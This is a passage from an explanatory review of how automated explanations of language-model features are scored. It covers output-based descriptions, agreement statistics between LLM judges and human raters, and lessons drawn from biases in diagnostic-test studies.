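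Low purity is harder to interpret. In one case, Puri and colleagues attribute it to a feature that responds to several unrelated things. Their framework accepts such features if the description lists everything they respond to, so a longer description might have scored well. Rewriting the description and scoring the same feature again would test this. When Puri and colleagues replaced Neuronpedia's descriptions with their own, average clarity for a Gemma Scope SAE rose from 0.43 to 0.57 and purity from 0.60 to 0.69, so the original descriptions were partly responsible for the low scores. They had used their measures to refine the prompts that produced the new descriptions, which may have contributed to the increase.

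The measures don't match simulation scores. Choosing the 10% of neurons in a Llama model with the best simulation scores raised clarity and responsiveness only slightly and lowered purity. An SAE with about 65,000 features also did worse than one with 16,000 on all four measures, although Paulo and colleagues had found that larger SAEs score higher on detection and fuzzing. The two studies used different models, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but comparing SAEs of different sizes requires more than one kind of score.

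Three of the four measures still depend on a language model's ratings, while clarity checks its predictions against activations alone. Van der Ben and colleagues found that a purity score of this kind had an intraclass correlation near zero between random draws, so a diagnosis of one feature should rest on several draws.

### Describing what a feature does to the output

If a researcher wants to steer a model, a description of the feature's effect is more useful than a description of its inputs. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, produce such descriptions in two ways. The cheaper one multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final internal state into a score for each token:

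w = W_U · LayerNorm(v)

Here v is the direction, W_U is the matrix, and the largest entries of w belong to the tokens that the feature promotes. The other method raises the feature's activation while the model reads 32 random prompts, and records which tokens' scores change most. In both cases, an explainer reads the list of tokens and writes a description.

The researchers test whether a description correctly identifies what activates a feature and how the feature affects the model's output. For the input test, a language model writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the description passes if the first group has the higher average activation. For the output test, the researchers amplify the feature while the model continues prompts such as "I think", then do the same with two random features. A judge reads the three sets of text and picks the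 one that matches the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

Descriptions based on strongly activating examples generally did better on the input test, and output-based descriptions did better on the output test, often by 15 to 30 percentage points. An explainer given both kinds of evidence usually did better on both tests than one given only one kind. The input test is lenient, since any difference in the averages counts as a pass, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe the output test as fairly noisy. *SAEExplainer* still used versions of both tests in 2026.

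Paulo and colleagues score effects differently. Their intervention score measures how much easier it is to guess the explanation after reading text from the altered model:

S = average log p(z | altered text) − average log p(z | normal text)

where z is the explanation and p is the probability that a language model assigns to it. A score of 3 means that the altered text makes the explanation about 20 times as probable (e³ ≈ 20). A strong enough push makes any feature easy to describe, because the model just repeats one word. The researchers therefore compare features only at a fixed strength, measured by how far the intervention shifts the model's next-token probabilities.

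Features from a trained SAE scored higher than those from a randomly initialised SAE, and real explanations scored higher than random ones. Intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. The two scores rated different explanations of each feature, one written from its inputs and one from its effects, so the correlation doesn't mean that features with accurate explanations have weak effects. It suggests that some features are easier to describe by their effects than by their inputs, like the one that makes the model write about reputation.

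### A feature for business that produces war

Gur-Arieh and colleagues give an example of a feature whose two descriptions differ. It is active mainly on sentences about competition in finance and business, but when they amplify it, the model writes about war.

Suppose the explanation is "competitive business situations". In detection, the judge would accept passages about rival bids and price cuts, and the score would be high because the feature is active on them. In the output test, the judge would compare the explanation with text about war and with text from two random features. The war text would not obviously match, so the explanation would probably fail. The explanation "war" would pass the output test but could fail detection, because a history of the Napoleonic Wars might not activate the feature. Together, the two explanations suggest that the feature promotes the idea of war in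 business and social settings, as in "trade war", "bidding war" and "culture war".

The low causal score doesn't refute the input explanation because the two tests concern different steps of the computation. An input explanation describes how the text determines the activation. When researchers steer the model, they set the activation by hand, so the result doesn't depend on how the text would have determined it. The low score is evidence against the claim that the feature makes the model write about business, and against using "competitive business situations" as a label for steering.

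A causal score can also be low even when the feature matters. Other features may carry the same information, as in the experiments with years. The feature may suppress a concept rather than promote it, which Puri and colleagues say their faithfulness measure can't capture well. Or it may affect something hard to put into words, such as a token's position in the text.

The input and output descriptions of a feature seem to differ often. Gur-Arieh's group compared them for 100 SAE features, using descriptions that had passed both tests. The two were similar for 41 features. For 23, they covered different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23, the output description was a more general version of the input one. The remaining 13 pairs had no clear relation.

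### From known functions to unknown ones

A method that fails on known functions is unlikely to do better on unknown ones, but success on known functions is weaker evidence that it will work on unknown ones. Researchers usually know a unit's function because someone chose it, and people choose functions that have names. The neuron for coffee mugs has a two-word description by design, while a feature in the middle of a network may not have a short description at all. In one image network, Kopf and colleagues found that explanations scored lower in earlier layers than in later ones. In Gemma 2, Puri's group found an average clarity of 0.67 at layer 20 but 0.44 at layer 12, where many of the features they inspected had several unrelated meanings. Part of this gap may be due to the group having tuned its method on layer 20.

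Results about scoring formulas should carry over well from known functions to SAE features, because a formula depends only on the activations and the labels. If a formula barely penalises a broad explanation of a rare known function, it will also barely penalise a broad explanation of a rare SAE feature. A judge's error rate should carry over if the test descriptions are as long and as vague as real ones. Average scores carry over least, because they depend on how hard the functions are to explain.

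SAEs pose a further problem because a realistic test needs both known features and text. Chanin used a synthetic model with 16,384 known feature directions to check whether an SAE had found the right ones. But the model generates activations without text, so an explainer has nothing to read. Chanin could therefore use it to validate three other SAEBench metrics, but not automated interpretability.

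A rule that runs on ordinary text would be a closer match to an SAE feature. For example, a rule that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't" takes a few lines of code, gives the true activation for every passage in a corpus, and can activate as rarely as a typical SAE feature. Researchers could add a second, unrelated trigger or some weak activity on stray words, and run the whole pipeline on the result. Because they would know the correct description, they could trace each wrong answer to the explainer or the judge. The test couldn't cover features that have no short description, because people have to be able to write the rules down.

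## Agreement between language model judges and human raters

Most features have no known function, so researchers can't check a judge's answers against a list of correct ones. Instead, they often defend the judge by showing that people give the same answers. Researchers in content analysis have long worked with this kind of evidence. They have trained raters sort texts, such as news articles or interviews, into categories, and they check that several raters would choose the same labels before drawing conclusions from them. Their measures of agreement show how a judge can agree with a person on 97% of passages and still miss most of the ones the person marked.

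### Four measures of agreement

Suppose a judge and a person use the same explanation to label 1,000 passages. Each marks 20 as matching it, but only five passages are in both sets.

| | Person says yes | Person says no |
|---|---|---|
| Judge says yes | 5 | 15 |
| Judge says no | 15 | 965 |

Percent agreement is the share of passages with matching labels, here (5 + 965)/1,000 = 97%. Nearly all of it comes from the 965 passages that neither marked. If each had picked 20 passages at random, they would still have agreed about 96% of the time.

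Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement we would expect if each rater kept the same rate of yes answers but answered independently. Both raters say yes 2% of the time, so p_e = 0.02² + 0.98² = 0.9608 and κ = 0.0092/0.0392 = 0.23. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

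Krippendorff's alpha works with disagreement instead:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the share of passages on which the labels differ, here 0.03. D_e is the chance that two labels drawn at random from all raters' pooled labels differ. Of the 2,000 labels, 40 are yes, so D_e = 2 × 40 × 1,960 / (2,000 × 1,999) = 0.03922 and α = 0.24. With two raters and a large sample, alpha is usually close to kappa, but it also works with more raters, missing labels and graded scales.

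Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. For two categories,

p_e = 2π(1 − π)

where π is the average rate of yes answers. AC1 assumes that raters guess on only some of the items, and that they guess little when they put nearly everything in one category. In the example, p_e is only 0.0392, so AC1 is 0.97.

Kappa is 0.23 and AC1 is 0.97 on the same labels, although both correct for chance agreement. A useful check is to recompute both with a judge that answers no to every passage.

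| Measure | Judge in the example | Judge that always says no |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.24 | −0.01 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Agreement on yes | 0.25 | 0.00 |

The last row is the share of all yes answers that the other rater matched, 2 × 5/(20 + 20). The judge that never answers yes gets the higher percent agreement and the higher AC1, so neither measure is suitable as the main evidence for a judge of rare features.

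### What a low kappa means for rare features

One weakness of kappa is that it depends heavily on how common the category is. Suppose a judge and a person each recognise 90% of the passages that fit an explanation, wrongly accept 2% of the others, and make their mistakes independently.

| Passages that fit | Percent agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89% | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 10% | 95% | 0.72 | 0.93 |
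| 1% | 96% | 0.27 | 0.96 |
| 0.1% | 96% | 0.04 | 0.96 |

Kappa falls from 0.78 to 0.04 although neither rater has become less accurate. The fall reflects a real problem, though people sometimes call it a paradox. When 1% of passages fit, 69% of each rater's yes answers are wrong, and when 0.1% fit, 96% are wrong. Precision fell for the same reason in the "stop" example.

Kappa is a reasonable guide to how far we can trust the yes labels in one collection of text, but it isn't a fixed property of the judge. A researcher who measures a kappa of 0.78 on a test set where half the passages fit should expect a much lower kappa in ordinary text, where fewer passages fit.

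Kappa and alpha are also imprecise when few passages fit. If the judge and the person in the first example had both said yes to seven passages instead of five, kappa would have been 0.34 instead of 0.23. For a feature active on 0.1% of passages, a random sample of 200 has an 82% chance of containing no active passages. If both raters say no to everything, kappa and alpha are undefined because they require dividing zero by zero. The simplest remedy is to publish the four counts, since readers can compute any of these measures from them.

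### Three comparisons with people

Recent interpretability papers have compared judges with people in quite different ways. *C²R* (Jin and colleagues) did so for SAE features. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) explains the routing in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026), agents described the parts of small networks whose workings were already known.

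| Study | People | Sample | Agreement between judge and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | 3 | 30 features, 15 passages each | 97.3% match; correlation of 0.74 |
| Lasy and colleagues | 2 | 25 sub-networks, 6 passages each | 86% match; kappa of 0.60 |
| Khan and colleagues | 2 | 110 descriptions of parts, 62 of whole tasks | Kappa of 0.48 to 0.86, depending on the criterion |

The 97.3% match in *C²R* probably reflects stronger agreement beyond chance than the 97% in the worked example. Jin and colleagues don't give the number of active passages among the 15. If there were about four, as in SAEBench's test, a 97.3% match would correspond to a kappa of roughly 0.93. Even with only one, kappa would be about 0.78.

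The more serious problem is that the annotators did not use the judge's explanations. Each annotator looked at a feature's examples, wrote an explanation, and used it to predict the activations. The study therefore compares two complete pipelines, one human and one automated. If both the annotator and the explainer understood the feature, the two sets of predictions would match, so agreement is weak evidence that the judge reads a given explanation as a person would.

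The correlation, computed on the features' scores rather than on individual predictions, was 0.63, 0.74 and 0.86 for the three annotators. With 30 features, a correlation of 0.74 has a 95% interval of about 0.52 to 0.87, so the differences between annotators could be due to chance. The correlation can be modest even when nearly all the predictions match, because many features have similar scores and a single changed answer can reorder them.

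Lasy and colleagues ran a cleaner test by giving two people the same task as the judge, GPT-5.6 Luna. The two people agreed with each other on 81% of the passages, with a kappa of 0.49, which implies that they would have agreed on about 62% by chance. The judge agreed with people slightly more often than they agreed with each other, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The paper concludes that the judge is at least as consistent as a human rater. That seems right, but the two people agreed with each other at a kappa of only 0.49, which isn't a high standard. Their disagreement may be partly due to the wording of the explanations. According to one explanation, a sub-network handles words for injuries, "technical and structured writing", the endings of brand names, and electronic components. Two careful readers could easily disagree about what counts as structured writing.

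Khan's group found that agreement depends on the question. Two graduate students and two language models rated the agents' work on three criteria. For the graded criteria, the researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which counts a one-step disagreement half as much as a two-step disagreement.

| Criterion | Between the two people | Between people and judges |
|---|---|---|
| The description of the whole task is correct | 0.96 | 0.86 |
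| The description of one part's role is correct | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| The planned experiment would test the hypothesis | 0.46 | 0.48 |

The third criterion required more judgment than the first two, for which the raters had a correct answer to compare with. For example, one agent claimed that a part of a network reads signals from earlier positions and averages them, and planned to test this by disabling the part. Disabling it would show that the part matters but not that it works by averaging, so the plan counted as partly sound. On a smaller sample, one person's ratings on this criterion agreed with GPT-5.4's at a kappa of 0.23 and with Gemini 3.1 Pro's at 0.59. Khan and colleagues decided not to use the criterion as an official metric.

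These figures compare the lower of the two people's scores with the lower of the two judges' scores, so they don't describe any single judge. Using the lower score is sensible for a benchmark meant to avoid giving too much credit. Most features have no reference answer, so a rubric for giving an overall opinion of a feature's explanation is probably closer to the third criterion than to the first.

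### When experts' explanations score worse

In 2026, Parkhamchuk and Payne compared explanations of 27 Gemma Scope features written by interpretability researchers, by an agent that could run experiments on the features, and by EleutherAI's delphi pipeline. The researchers could test their own prompts on Neuronpedia and steer the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the automated explanations and judged all three sets.

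| Source of explanation | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

The experts had the best explanation for only one of the 27 features. The post's summary overstates the gap by comparing the experts' detection score (58%) with the other methods' average scores (82% and 84%). The experts' average score is still 14 to 16 points below those of the other methods, and their detection score is 23 to 27 points below.

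Parkhamchuk and Payne take the result as weak evidence that the features themselves limit the scores. Many features may have no clean description, in which case more careful research can't help. Some of their data fit this explanation. The best average score from any source was 91.6% for features that respond mostly to one token, and 76.7% for those whose activity is most spread out. A limit set by the features could also explain why the agent did no better than delphi. But the experts were behind in every group, and a limit that applies to all three sources can't explain why they did so much worse.

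They also argue that the judge penalises careful explanations. One feature strongly supports this. Delphi's explanation, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection, while the expert's explanation, which also covered "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%. Anyone who applied the expert's explanation correctly would accept every passage that contains "so far". If the inactive passages were random, few would contain any of these phrases, so the longer explanation should have scored about as well. The judge probably misapplied it. The embedding scores also support the argument. Embedding scoring uses no judge and measures how similar an explanation is to each passage by comparing numerical representations of their meaning. With this method, the experts scored less than two points below Delphi.

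Some of the experts' explanations may have been unsuited to the test. One was that the feature predicts a next word related to applications, which might be true and useful for steering but doesn't help a judge decide which passages to accept. It scored 55%, against 85.5% for delphi's description of the input. The automated explanations also had an advantage, because the agent could see its scores while it worked. For one feature, it tried 45 rewordings while seeking a two-point gain. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring explanation beat both the agent and delphi.

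Researchers could distinguish between these possibilities by asking other people to label the same test passages using the experts' explanations. If those people scored well, the problem would be the judge. If they also scored badly, the explanations would be wrong or too hard to apply.

### What content analysts do before coding

The experts wrote for readers who wanted to know about edge cases and effects on the output, while the judge used what they wrote only to decide which passages to accept. Before anyone labels the data, content analysts try to settle such differences in a codebook, which defines each category, gives examples, and sets rules for borderline cases. A codebook for detection would need to specify whether an explanation about sentence-ending punctuation covers question marks, and whether one brief mention of coffee is enough for a passage to fit "coffee culture". Without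 such rules, a person and a judge can disagree even when both understand the explanation.

Raters then practise on texts outside the final sample, discuss their disagreements, and revise the codebook. They then label the final sample independently, because if they discussed those texts first, high agreement might only show that some raters had persuaded others. Klaus Krippendorff, who developed alpha, recommends a value of at least 0.80 and considers 0.667 the lowest acceptable level for tentative conclusions. The 0.49 between the people in *RouterInterp* and the 0.46 for experimental plans in Khan's study are both below 0.667, although they are kappas rather than alphas.

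Khan and colleagues followed much of this procedure. Their raters had written definitions and an example for each score, worked separately, and didn't know which model had produced which answer. The annotators in Jin's study had less guidance. Their instructions, like the judge's, told them to avoid being "overly specific" when interpreting an explanation, which leaves a lot to individual judgment.

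Analysts also report agreement separately for each category and criterion. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) shows why this is useful. Five language models interpreted 712 excerpts from interviews with mathematics teachers, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated the interpretations. Three trained people rated each item in a sample of 60, using a rubric that defined high and low scores. The judge's ratings followed the broad differences between the five models, and its coherence scores came closest to people's ratings. But its faithfulness and correctness ratings often differed from people's on single excerpts, especially where the speaker wasn't being literal. Han and colleagues recommend using such judges to rule out weak models, not to replace human judgment. If the same holds for feature explanations, agreement on averages would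 not justify trusting the judge on a single feature.

### Shared mistakes

Even perfect agreement doesn't show that the labels are correct, and a judge's agreement with itself is especially weak evidence. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small models score 300 answers three times each on a scale from 0 to 100. Llama 3 8B gave exactly the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5 7B did so for 92.3%. Yet their correlations with the average of nine people's scores were only 0.28 and 0.34, and both models scored the answers higher than the people did, Llama by 23 points on average. The average correlation between pairs of people was 0.97, so noise in their ratings can't explain the models' low correlations with them.

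Agreement between a judge and a person is better evidence than agreement between two judges, because a judge and a person are less likely to make the same mistakes. They can still both be misled by a wrong explanation. If the explanation is "references to coffee", both will expect the feature to respond to a passage about espresso, and both will be wrong if it responds only to the letters "coff". A high kappa therefore suggests that the judge applies explanations correctly, but it doesn't measure how accurately they describe the feature.

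The figures in *C²R* suggest that such shared mistakes are common. On the two types of SAE that the annotators saw, about 8% of the judge's predictions were wrong, but the annotators disagreed with only 2.7% of its predictions. If the 30 features in the comparison were typical, people must have made the same wrong prediction in at least two-thirds of the cases where the judge was wrong. The match rate doesn't show why. Perhaps nothing in the text indicated whether the feature would be active, or perhaps the people and the explainer drew the same mistaken conclusion from the same examples.

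Shared training can also lead raters to make the same mistakes. If all raters follow a codebook rule to count any mention of a topic, they will agree more often even if the rule is bad. Content analysts therefore treat agreement as necessary for accurate labels, but not as proof of them. Human labels also contain errors, and researchers can estimate the error rates and correct for them.

### Agreement among explainers in DECODE

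*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of consensus from content analysis to explainers. Its system displays explanations of the same feature by Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Kim, Lee and colleagues treat the three models as independent coders and assume that an explanation is more reliable when the models agree.

To measure agreement, the system splits each explanation into phrases and groups phrases with similar meanings. With N explainers, the score is

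S = (1/N) Σ_k w_k (n_k − 1)/(N − 1)

where n_k is the number of explainers with a phrase in group k, and w_k is the total weight of the phrases in it. Each explainer's phrases have a total weight of 1, so a long explanation counts no more than a short one. If all three explainers write "references to coffee", S is 1. If one of them instead writes "words containing 'coff'" and the system puts that phrase in a separate group, S falls to 1/3. For a feature that also responds to "coffin", the correct answer would lower the score.

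Kim and colleagues recognise that explainers can share a bias. They add detection, fuzzing and embedding scores as a second source of evidence, though Llama is both one of the explainers and the judge. They also had three interpretability researchers each spend about two hours sorting features of a Gemma 2 9B SAE into five categories. The categories include features with good explanations, features whose explanations miss a pattern, and "noisy" features with no coherent pattern. A classifier then extended each researcher's labels to all 16,384 features.

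The group evaluated the results against a reference set built from the 233 features that at least one researcher had labelled by hand. The table gives the macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each category, so rare categories count as much as common ones.

| Source of labels | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Automated scores with fixed thresholds | 0.36 |
| One researcher plus classifier | 0.37 to 0.41 |
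| Two researchers plus classifiers | 0.50 to 0.54 |
| Three researchers | 0.62 |

Human review was most useful for noisy features. The score-based rule identified only 10% of them and classed 58% as having good explanations. Individual researchers, with their classifiers, identified 67% to 87%. Relying on high scores therefore meant missing a kind of failure that people could see in the examples. But the researchers were stricter in general and recognised fewer of the good explanations than the rule did.

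Little of the improvement from one researcher to three came from people agreeing. Each researcher's hand-assigned labels already scored between 0.60 and 0.65, while the classifiers' labels scored only 0.23 to 0.29. Adding researchers mostly replaced the classifiers' labels with human ones, for a net gain of 158 correct labels across the three sessions. Majority voting was possible for only 33 features and produced a net gain of nine correct labels.

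Agreement between pairs of researchers was moderate to good, with kappas from 0.48 to 0.66. The researchers differed mainly in how readily they called a feature noisy. Each researcher's final labels included between 7,100 and 7,700 noisy features, but the number of features whose explanations missed a pattern in spelling or word form was 70 for one researcher and 1,187 for another.

The system can also make human review less independent. One researcher usually read the explainers' shared phrases before looking at the examples. For one feature, the phrase was "missing". The researcher found few matches and rejected the explanation, but later noticed paraphrases such as "citation omitted" and reversed the decision. The same happened with two other features. The two researchers who studied the examples first had no such reversals, so Kim and colleagues recommend hiding the explainers' consensus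 until the reviewer has formed an opinion.

Kim and colleagues' own reference set has a similar weakness. One of them made the final decisions after consulting Claude Opus 4.8's labels and reasons, which could have swayed the decisions. They say the set reflects that author's reading of the categories and isn't independent ground truth. The macro-F1 scores therefore measure agreement with one more rater, although that rater had more time per feature than the researchers did.

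Checking whether explainers agree still seems useful for deciding which features people should look at first, since disagreement is easy to detect and suggests that something may be wrong. Agreement is less informative, because explainers that have seen similar examples can make the same mistake. Kim and colleagues suggest sending only the borderline features to additional experts and recording each decision in a shared codebook, so that later reviewers and the classifiers trained on their labels apply the same rules.

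## Lessons from studies of diagnostic tests

Two raters can agree about what an explanation covers and both be wrong about when the feature is active. Medical researchers measure the accuracy of a new diagnostic test by comparing it with a reference standard, the best available way to find out who has the condition. They have found that the design of a study can make a test look much better than it is. In feature scoring, researchers similarly compare predictions of when a feature is active with its actual activations.

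| Diagnostic study | Feature scoring |
|---|---|
| Patient | Passage |
| Condition | The feature is active on the passage |
| Test under study | The explanation, as the judge reads it |
| Reference standard, such as a biopsy | The recorded activation |
| Prevalence of the condition | Activation frequency |
| Share of positive results that are correct | Precision |

The test is the explanation and the judge together, because an explanation doesn't label any passages until someone reads it.

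### Severe cases and healthy controls

A blood test for an infection may do very well when researchers try it on intensive care patients and healthy volunteers, but worse among people who see a doctor about a mild fever, because some of them have the infection and others have something similar. Researchers call this spectrum bias. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, explain that very sick patients inflate sensitivity and very healthy controls inflate specificity.

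Two large reviews, by Lijmer and colleagues in 1999 and Rutjes and colleagues in 2006, measured the effect using the diagnostic odds ratio:

DOR = (true positives × true negatives) / (false positives × false negatives)

The relative diagnostic odds ratio (DOR) is the DOR of studies with a design flaw divided by the DOR of studies without it, and it is above 1 if the flaw inflates accuracy. Lijmer's group found a relative DOR of 3.0 (95% interval 2.0 to 4.5) for studies with a separate control group. Rutjes's group found 4.9 for studies that compared severe cases with healthy controls. But only five of their 487 studies made this comparison, so the interval is wide, from 0.6 to 37.3, and includes 1, which would mean no inflation.

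A test with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.80 has a DOR of 16. A relative DOR of 3 would triple that to 48, which corresponds to a sensitivity and specificity of about 0.87.

The effect of spectrum bias varies between tests. In *Accuracy of Presepsin in Sepsis Diagnosis*, a review of a blood test, the AUROC was 0.90 in studies whose controls included healthy people and 0.85 in the others. In *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis*, leaving out four studies with separate control groups made no material difference, although sensitivity in the remaining five ranged from 0.59 to 0.92. Readers therefore can't correct for the bias by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

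### Strong activations and random text

Top-and-random sampling has the same design, with the strongest activations as the severe cases and random text as the healthy controls. Some newer pipelines have fixed the problem for active passages. Paulo and colleagues sample them from each tenth of the activation distribution, and Kim and colleagues take five from each quarter. Including weaker activations matters because explanations written from a feature's strongest examples quickly lose sensitivity on weaker ones. Both pipelines still choose inactive passages at random.

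A near miss is a passage that fits the explanation but on which the feature is inactive. If near misses make up 1% of text, a test set with 20 random inactive passages has about an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of containing none. On such a test set, a judge that applied the explanation perfectly would have a specificity of 1. But if the feature is active on 0.1% of text, at least 10 of every 11 passages that fit the explanation are near misses. A researcher would need about 300 random passages to have a 95% chance of finding at least one near miss.

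Medical researchers can avoid spectrum bias with a cohort study, in which they recruit everyone with certain symptoms and then find out who has the condition. Paulo and Belrose (2025) did something similar for features in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*. They used a transcoder, a network like an SAE that computes a layer's output from its input. For each of the transcoder's 32,768 features, Llama 3 8B used the explanation to predict the feature's activation on the last token of randomly sampled pieces of text. Average specificity was around 80%.

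A specificity of 80% is far too low when only 32 of the transcoder's features are active on any token, because it would produce about 6,500 false positives per token. Even 99% would produce about 330. When Paulo and Belrose replaced the real activations with predicted ones, adjusted to match the real distribution, the language model predicted text about as badly as it did with the transcoder's output set to zero. Paulo and Belrose attribute this mainly to explanations that aren't specific enough, but the judge, Llama 3 8B, is a small model, and some of the false positives may be its errors.

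Explanations with higher ordinary detection scores, measured on 100 active and 100 inactive passages, also had higher sensitivity and specificity in this experiment. A balanced test can therefore help rank explanations, even though it doesn't show how many false positives those explanations would produce in ordinary text.

### Searching for near misses

Researchers can find near misses more efficiently by looking at passages that activate a similar feature. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes two features of one SAE whose directions have a cosine similarity of 0.76. One is active on "they" and the other on "he" or "she", and the two features were never active together in a new sample of text. Suppose the explanation of the first feature is "third-person pronouns". A judge should accept every passage that activates the second feature, so if those passages made up the inactive half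 of the test, specificity would be 0 and balanced accuracy at most 0.5.

Features can also have exactly the same explanation. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* gives the example of a feature that shares the label "plural nouns" with 100 other features in the paper's data. A score of 0.95 would not show that the label fits this feature better than the other 100.

Explanations score considerably lower when the inactive passages are harder to tell from active ones. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* scored explanations of 100 random features from an SAE for each of eight models. With Qwen2.5 32B as the explainer and Mistral Small as the judge, the average AUROC was 0.79 with random inactive passages and 0.68 with inactive passages on which a similar feature was active. With the roles swapped, the averages were 0.76 and 0.68.

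The choice of passages can also change which SAE looks better. The paper compares ordinary SAEs with altered ones, which the researchers train after removing one dominant direction from the activations. The table gives the AUROC for the 100 features that matter most to each model's predictions, with Mistral writing the explanations and Qwen judging them.

| Model | Random passages: ordinary SAE | Random passages: altered SAE | Similar-feature passages: ordinary SAE | Similar-feature passages: altered SAE |
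|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.665 | 0.715 | 0.629 | 0.619 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.586 | 0.699 | 0.625 | 0.621 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.669 | 0.743 | 0.554 | 0.631 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.831 | 0.733 | 0.779 | 0.581 |

With the harder passages, the altered SAE loses its advantage on GPT-2 and Qwen but keeps it on Pythia. On Llama, where it was already behind, the gap doubles. But with Qwen as the explainer and Mistral as the judge, the altered SAE keeps a clear lead on GPT-2 and Qwen even with the harder passages. The result therefore depends on the explainer and judge as well as the passages.

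Another approach is to search by meaning. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) joins a feature's active passages into one string, converts it into a numerical representation of its meaning, and picks the inactive passages with the most similar representations. For the feature that responds to "coff", this would probably find passages about espresso, which would show that the explanation "references to coffee" is wrong. It would be less useful for the "stop" feature, whose near misses share a word but not a topic.

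*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) chooses passages by activation. Each test has 20 passages on which the feature is active, 10 on which its activation is zero, and 10 on which it comes close to its threshold without reaching it. The last 10 may contain a weaker form of the concept the explanation describes, and an explanation that doesn't mention strength gives the judge no reason to reject them.

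It would be best to report specificity separately for the two groups of inactive passages. A judge that accepted all ten passages just below the threshold and rejected the other ten would have an overall specificity of 0.5. A judge that accepted half of each group would get the same score, although it would produce far more false positives in ordinary text.

### Verification bias

Angiography, an X-ray of the arteries after an injection of dye, is the reference standard for coronary artery disease. The result of an earlier heart scan can affect whether doctors perform angiography, so studies may miss people who have the disease but a normal scan. This is called verification bias. Pavlou and colleagues describe a study in which a scan called SPECT appeared to have a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 13%. After a correction for the missing patients, the sensitivity was 65% and the specificity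 was 67%.

Feature scoring mostly avoids this problem because researchers can measure the activation on every passage with little compute. The main exception is a test that uses only text written to fit the explanation, which is like performing angiography only on patients with abnormal scans. Such a test can't find active passages that the explanation misses.

Verification bias is a greater danger when researchers check the judge itself, because the reference standard is then a careful human reading, which is expensive. Suppose a judge labels 200 of 10,000 passages as fitting the explanation. People check all 200, but only 98 of the other 9,800. Of the labels they check, 100 of the "yes" labels are correct and one of the "no" labels is wrong.

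| | Checked passages only | After scaling up the "no" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct "yes" answers | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong "yes" answers | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong "no" answers | 1 | 100 |
| Correct "no" answers | 97 | 9,700 |
| Sensitivity | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Specificity | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Each checked "no" answer represents 100 answers. Before the results are scaled up to account for this, the judge seems to catch nearly everything but raise many false alarms. Scaling up reverses both findings. Balanced accuracy hardly changes, so a researcher who looked only at that would not notice the problem. However, the corrected sensitivity is very uncertain because it depends on a single passage.

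Another form of verification bias occurs when positive and negative results get different reference tests. In a study of lung scans for blood clots, 131 patients had normal or nearly normal scans. Of these, 57 had angiography, while doctors followed the other 74 for a year and saw no evidence of a clot. The scans were correct for 91% of the patients who had angiography, and for 96% of all 131 when the study included the 74 followed patients. A similar bias would occur if people checked a judge's "yes" answers and another language model checked its "no" answers.

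### Incorporation and review bias

Incorporation bias occurs when the test being evaluated is part of the reference standard. Pavlou and colleagues give the example of a study of scans for detecting blocked or broken shunts, which are tubes that drain fluid from the brain. The reference standard was the neurosurgeons' decision to operate, which they made after looking at the same scans. Incorporation bias was the most common problem with the reference standard in the studies covered by *The diagnostic accuracy of serological tests for Lyme borreliosis in Europe*, a review of blood tests for Lyme disease.

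This problem can affect rubric ratings, whose only reference standard is the judge's own opinion, but not recorded activations, which the network computes without using the explanation.

Choosing a test's threshold after seeing the results can also inflate its measured accuracy. The closest counterpart for feature explanations is trying several and reporting the one that scores highest on the same passages. Suppose five explanations are equally good, but chance makes their scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest score will be about 0.06 too high on average. Scoring the chosen explanation on new passages would remove this bias.

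Review bias occurs when someone interprets one of two tests being compared while knowing the result of the other. A study of Doppler ultrasound for blood clots in the legs compared it with X-rays of the veins, but did not report that the people reading the X-rays were unaware of the ultrasound results. They may have looked harder for a clot if the ultrasound had found one.

The marks Chen studied in fuzzing can give a judge the same kind of hint, although Llama's accuracy didn't depend on them. Human reviewers can have a similar problem, like the researcher in Kim's study who read the explainers' shared phrases before the examples.

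The medical evidence is weaker for these biases than for spectrum bias. *Sources of variation and bias in studies of diagnostic accuracy* (2004), a systematic review, found limited evidence about review bias and none about incorporation bias. The table gives the relative DORs from the two large reviews, with 95% intervals.

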